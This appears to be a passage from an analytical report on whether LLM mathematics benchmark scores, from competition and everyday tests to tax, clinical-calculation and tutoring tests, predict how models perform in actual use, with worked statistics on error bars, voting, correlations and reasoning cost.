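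Counting repeated answers as separate questions can make error bars too narrow. Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 91.3% on four contests, with a 95% margin of error of 2.4 points. They say they calculate the margin from the number of questions, which was 130, but the reported margin matches a calculation from 520, the number of answers after four attempts at each question. If the four attempts at each question always had the same result, the correct margin would be about 4.9 points. The true figure is probably between 2.4 and 4.9 points.

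Balunovic and colleagues defend small contests because organisers use them to rank people. They also found correlations above 80% between model rankings on the AIME and two other contests. Hochlehnert and colleagues, by contrast, consider model comparisons on 30 questions unreliable. Both can be right, because Balunovic and colleagues compared models with very different abilities over several contests, while Hochlehnert and colleagues looked at small models that were often only a few points apart. A short test can separate GPT-4o from GPT-5, but it can't reliably rank the first twelve models in Vals AI's table.

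### Best-of-several scores and scaffolds

Averaging repeated runs makes a score more precise without changing what it measures. Other ways of combining attempts produce a different score. Suppose a model solves a problem on half its attempts. Its average is 50%. If one success in eight attempts is enough, the score is

$$1 - 0.5^8 = 99.6\%,$$

and if all eight must succeed, it is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. The first of these scores measures the capability frontier and the second the reliability frontier.

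The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* scored 27.7% on AIME with one attempt per question and 56.5% with eight. If it had been equally likely to solve every question, eight attempts would have raised the score to 92.5%. There must therefore be many questions that it almost never solves, where extra attempts help little. The best-of-eight score also varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points instead of 2.0.

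A best-of-several score assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't benefit from one correct attempt among seven wrong ones, and a scaffold has to choose an attempt without the answer key. In the 2025 olympiad test by Balunovic and colleagues, where each model chose among its own 32 proofs, a grader noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors. The models were apparently choosing partly on correctness, not just on style. Producing 24 final proofs from GPT-5 this way cost about \$200.

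On final-answer problems, a scaffold can run a model several times and return the most common answer. If the model slips at random on 2% of its answers, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But if the model has a 40% chance of being right and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers that chance to 35%. Because voting removes careless slips but reinforces misunderstandings, a low error rate with voting is weak evidence about how the same model performs when a user asks it only once.

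## Which scores predict performance in actual use?

No published study seems to link a model's competition or everyday-level scores to the number of wrong answers its users get, so the evidence is indirect. Companies and researchers have counted the kinds of requests people make of models, and others have built tests from the work of accountants, doctors and teachers.

### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a model sort a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day, co-author David Deming writes on the blog forklightning. Calculation made up about 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Together these figures imply about 2.5 billion messages a day, of which about 76 million are requests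 for a calculation.

The two shares are only a rough guide to how much people use ChatGPT for mathematics. Tutoring covers every school subject. Each message could also go under only one of 24 topics, so a question about scaling a recipe for ten guests probably counts as cooking. The topics also don't show how difficult the questions are.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Coursework accounted for 19.6% of conversations and paid work for 20.8%. Science and mathematics dominated the coursework in all four countries. The participants were online gig workers, many of them students, so these shares don't describe whole populations.

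OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT to understand mathematics and science. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts about 1.3 million weekly users who discuss advanced topics in those subjects, meaning research questions that need graduate-level expertise. Both figures are the company's own, and their definitions differ, but that difference can't explain a ratio of about a hundred to one.

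Most users bring ordinary problems, as defenders of everyday-level tests say, but much of what people ask falls between everyday and competition tests. The topics that OpenAI lists for its learners include compound interest, linear equations and trigonometric identities, which are harder than anything in GSM8K. They also call for standard methods, so the AIME doesn't represent them well either.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of their importance, since one new theorem may matter more than a million homework answers. And the counts leave out a lot of paid work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

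### Tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests whether a model can work out a complete US tax return for 2024 when given all the taxpayer's information. The test cases come from Column Tax, a tax software company. Human experts wrote them, and a conventional program verified the answers. A model gets credit for a return only if every line the test checks is exactly right, because that is what the tax authority expects. A second, more lenient score allows each line to be off by up to \$5.

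The difference between the two scores can separate a mistake about rules from a mistake in arithmetic. In 2024 a single person paid 10% on the first \$11,600 of taxable income and 12% on the next part. On an income of \$30,000, that gives

$$0.10 \times 11{,}600 + 0.12 \times 18{,}400 = 3{,}368.$$

But people with taxable incomes below \$100,000 have to look up their tax in a printed table, which treats everyone between \$30,000 and \$30,050 as if they had \$30,025. The table gives \$3,371, so a return based on a model's answer of \$3,368 would be incorrect even though the model's arithmetic is right.

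The 2025 study tested the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, and each model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The models misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged what taxpayers were eligible for. Because one wrong line fails the whole return, a few mistakes can lower the score a lot. A model that got each line of a 40-line return right 99% of the time, independently, would complete only 67% of returns without an error. This strict marking is fair here because a taxpayer can't file only the correct lines.

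These models are long out of date, and four are too few to show whether models that are better at competition problems are also better at tax returns. The errors do show that both kinds of mathematics test leave out the need to remember or look up rules. An AIME or GSM8K question contains everything the solver needs apart from school mathematics, but a tax return also depends on tax rules, which change every year.

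In *TaxCalcBench*, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives the text of all the relevant statutes along with the facts of the case. A model that fails this test must have misread a rule, applied it wrongly or miscalculated, because it didn't have to remember the rules.

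Vals AI's TaxEval goes further by marking the answer and the reasoning separately. According to *Thomson* (2026), only about one in six of the 1,223 TaxEval questions it used is mainly about numerical reasoning. In one question, a married couple with an income of \$300,000 receives interest from corporate and municipal bonds and sells a collectible after five years. Municipal bond interest is usually free of federal income tax, collectibles have their own maximum rate, and an additional tax on investment income applies to couples with incomes above \$250,000. The arithmetic is easy once the solver has worked out how these rules apply.

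### Clinical formulas and doses

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests whether a model can calculate a medical value, such as a dose, a date or a risk score, from a patient's notes. It covers 55 calculators that doctors use. Some apply an equation, and an answer is marked correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer. Others add up points according to rules, and the answer must match exactly.

A standard equation of the first kind estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1 mg per decilitre, it gives

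$$\frac{(140 - 60) \times 72}{72 \times 1} \times 0.85 = 68$$

millilitres a minute. The factor of 0.85 applies only to women. A model that forgets it answers 80, which is 18% too high, although its arithmetic is correct.

For the second kind, the arithmetic is rarely difficult. For example, the HAS-BLED score estimates a patient's risk of serious bleeding by adding points for risk factors. A 70-year-old who has had a stroke and takes aspirin scores 3. The hard part is finding those facts in several paragraphs of notes and knowing which of them count.

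*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) collects published scores on this benchmark of clinical calculations. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.8% when they had only the notes and the question. DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect score on the cleaned GSM8K did not predict that it would get about two thirds of these calculations wrong.

Competition skill was no better as a predictor. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on this task, scored 71.4%, and a model with only 3 billion parameters scored 51.3% after similar training. The scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark, but differences this large suggest that training on the task mattered more than general mathematical ability.

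Claude Opus 4.5, which could run Python code and reason at length, scored 61.3%. Code removes most arithmetic errors, so its wrong answers must mostly have come from wrong formulas, misread notes or mistakes in the answer key.

The MedCalc-Bench answer key had faults. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and a program calculated the original answers. If GPT-4 misread a note, a model that read it correctly was marked wrong, and a model trained on such answers could learn to repeat the mistake. The study recomputed the answers under physician supervision. A corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, is also available.

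The 2026 audit argues for an open-book test, in which the model can consult the formula. That would be closer to practice, since doctors normally use a calculator with the formula built in. It would also separate failures to recall the formula from problems with reading or judgement, which the closed-book test combines.

Neither version would measure how dangerous the errors are. If the right dose is 200 mg, answers from 190 to 210 mg count as correct. Answers of 212 mg and 2,000 mg each count as one error, although only the second is likely to harm the patient.

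### Teaching mathematics

A model can get every answer right and still be a bad tutor. If a pupil writes that $\frac12 + \frac13 = \frac25$ and the model replies only "$\frac56$", it has solved the problem, but the pupil may go on adding numerators together and denominators together.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, tested many models both on solving problems and on responding to pupils. To mark the responses, they trained another model that could tell expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. They found that being good at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model good at teaching. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, similarly found that in mathematics up to about age 14, leading models did very well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply principles of teaching, such as giving useful feedback or setting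 a suitable challenge.

*PersonaChatBench* (October 2026) had 20 models tutor simulated students who each wanted certain kinds of help. Among the conversations in which the mathematics was correct, at least one of the student's needs went partly or wholly unmet in 37.2% of those about MATH problems, 54.0% of those about problems from HARP (a set of US contest problems), and 68.3% of those about proof problems from IMO-Bench.

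The rise shows that a model can solve an olympiad problem correctly without explaining the solution helpfully. The models didn't necessarily become worse teachers, since olympiad proofs are harder to explain than MATH problems. The students were also simulated, and real students might want different things or be easier to please.

Another study, *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), had 117 real participants. Human annotators checked 146 of the AI tutor's messages that made a mathematical claim and judged about 97% correct, which leaves four or five mistakes. If mistakes are independent, a student who reads ten such messages has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one mistake, and is less likely than an expert to notice it. Accuracy therefore still matters in teaching, even if it is only part of the job.

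Teaching is also the one use here for which researchers have measured outcomes in people. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Unrestricted access to AI improved their results during practice but lowered their scores by 17% on a later test without AI. A tutor set up with teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. A benchmark score for the underlying model would not have shown this difference, because it came from the tutor's setup.

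### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

Developers often defend mathematics benchmarks as measures of general reasoning. If that is right, training that raises a model's mathematics scores should also make it better at other tasks.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, tests this on more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can run. All of them did impressively on recent mathematics benchmarks. The researchers also tested them on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They devised a Transferability Index to measure how far a model's gains in mathematics carry over to the other tasks.

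Some models with high mathematics scores had also become better at other tasks, but some had not. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a mathematics score as a stand-in for general ability.

Whether gains from training on mathematics carried over to other tasks seemed to depend on the type of training. In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers by its own route, produced gains that generalised well. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, often made it lose some of its general abilities.

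The result is from 2025 and concerns models that anyone can download. The leading companies train their models on far more than mathematics, so one of their models that scores high on olympiad problems may well have broad ability too, though the mathematics training needn't be the cause of it.

### How far correlations help

Scores on different tests usually rise together, as Balunovic and colleagues found for the AIME and two other contests, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. But even when scores on two tests correlate strongly across many models, the better of two good models on one test may not be the better one on the other.

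In the results of Vendrow and colleagues, the correlation between errors on cleaned GSM8K and errors on the high-school questions is 0.82 across the eight models whose error counts appear earlier. Without Mistral Small, by far the weakest of the eight, the correlation falls to 0.20, so most of the apparent agreement came from one model that did badly on both. Among the other seven, GSM8K scores were a poor predictor of performance on slightly harder school mathematics.

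The same thing happens with larger samples. Suppose that test scores and quality in use both follow a bell curve across models, with a correlation of $r$. If one model is $d$ standard deviations ahead of another on the test, the chance that it is also better in use is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1 - r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take $r = 0.9$, which would be an excellent correlation. With a lead of two standard deviations, the chance is 99.8%. With a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, it is 56%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

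A buyer choosing between the leading models is nearly always comparing models with similar scores. The correlation between scores and performance in actual use can help rule out a model that is far behind, but it can't justify preferring a model that answered one more AIME question correctly, or one that made two errors on GSM8K instead of three.

The most important correlation would be between scores on either kind of test and mistakes in real conversations, and measuring it looks feasible. Separating an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% by two standard errors takes about 2,400 marked calculations per model. If 3% of messages contain a calculation, a company would have to sample about 80,000 messages per model to find that many. It would then need people to mark the calculations, and would have to repeat the process for enough models to compare error rates with benchmark scores.

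Researchers outside the companies find it harder to get the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have 202,590, which would include about 6,000 calculations if the 3% share holds there too. But the conversations span more than three years and different models, and the two researchers studied what people asked for without checking whether the answers were right.

### The cost of answering easy questions

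A benchmark score predicts performance in use only if people run the model at the setting the tester chose. GPT-6.2 Astra is much less reliable at low reasoning effort, so someone who saw only its score at the highest effort would overestimate its reliability at low effort.

Always using the highest reasoning effort would waste tokens. In Ni's tests, high reasoning made Gemini 3 less accurate on shorter numbers and used about 21 times as many tokens, so a correct answer took about 22 times as many tokens as necessary.

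The extra reasoning did help on longer numbers. For every 100 requests, the user gets about 22 more right answers but pays for the equivalent of 2,000 additional minimal requests, or about 90 for each error avoided. That is worth paying when calculating a medicine dose, but not when answering a pub quiz.

GPT-6 Astra's results at low effort suggest that a few dozen tokens of reasoning may be enough for most easy tasks. Using 700 unnecessary tokens on each of the 76 million daily calculations would waste about 53 billion tokens a day.

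A company with routine requests needs to know how accurate a model is at each price it might pay. Competition results rarely help with this, because a long attempt at an olympiad problem is usually worth paying for. *TaxCalcBench* was designed to meet this need and tested every model at five levels of reasoning. The same approach would suit everyday-level tests, with accuracy and the number of tokens reported for each level.
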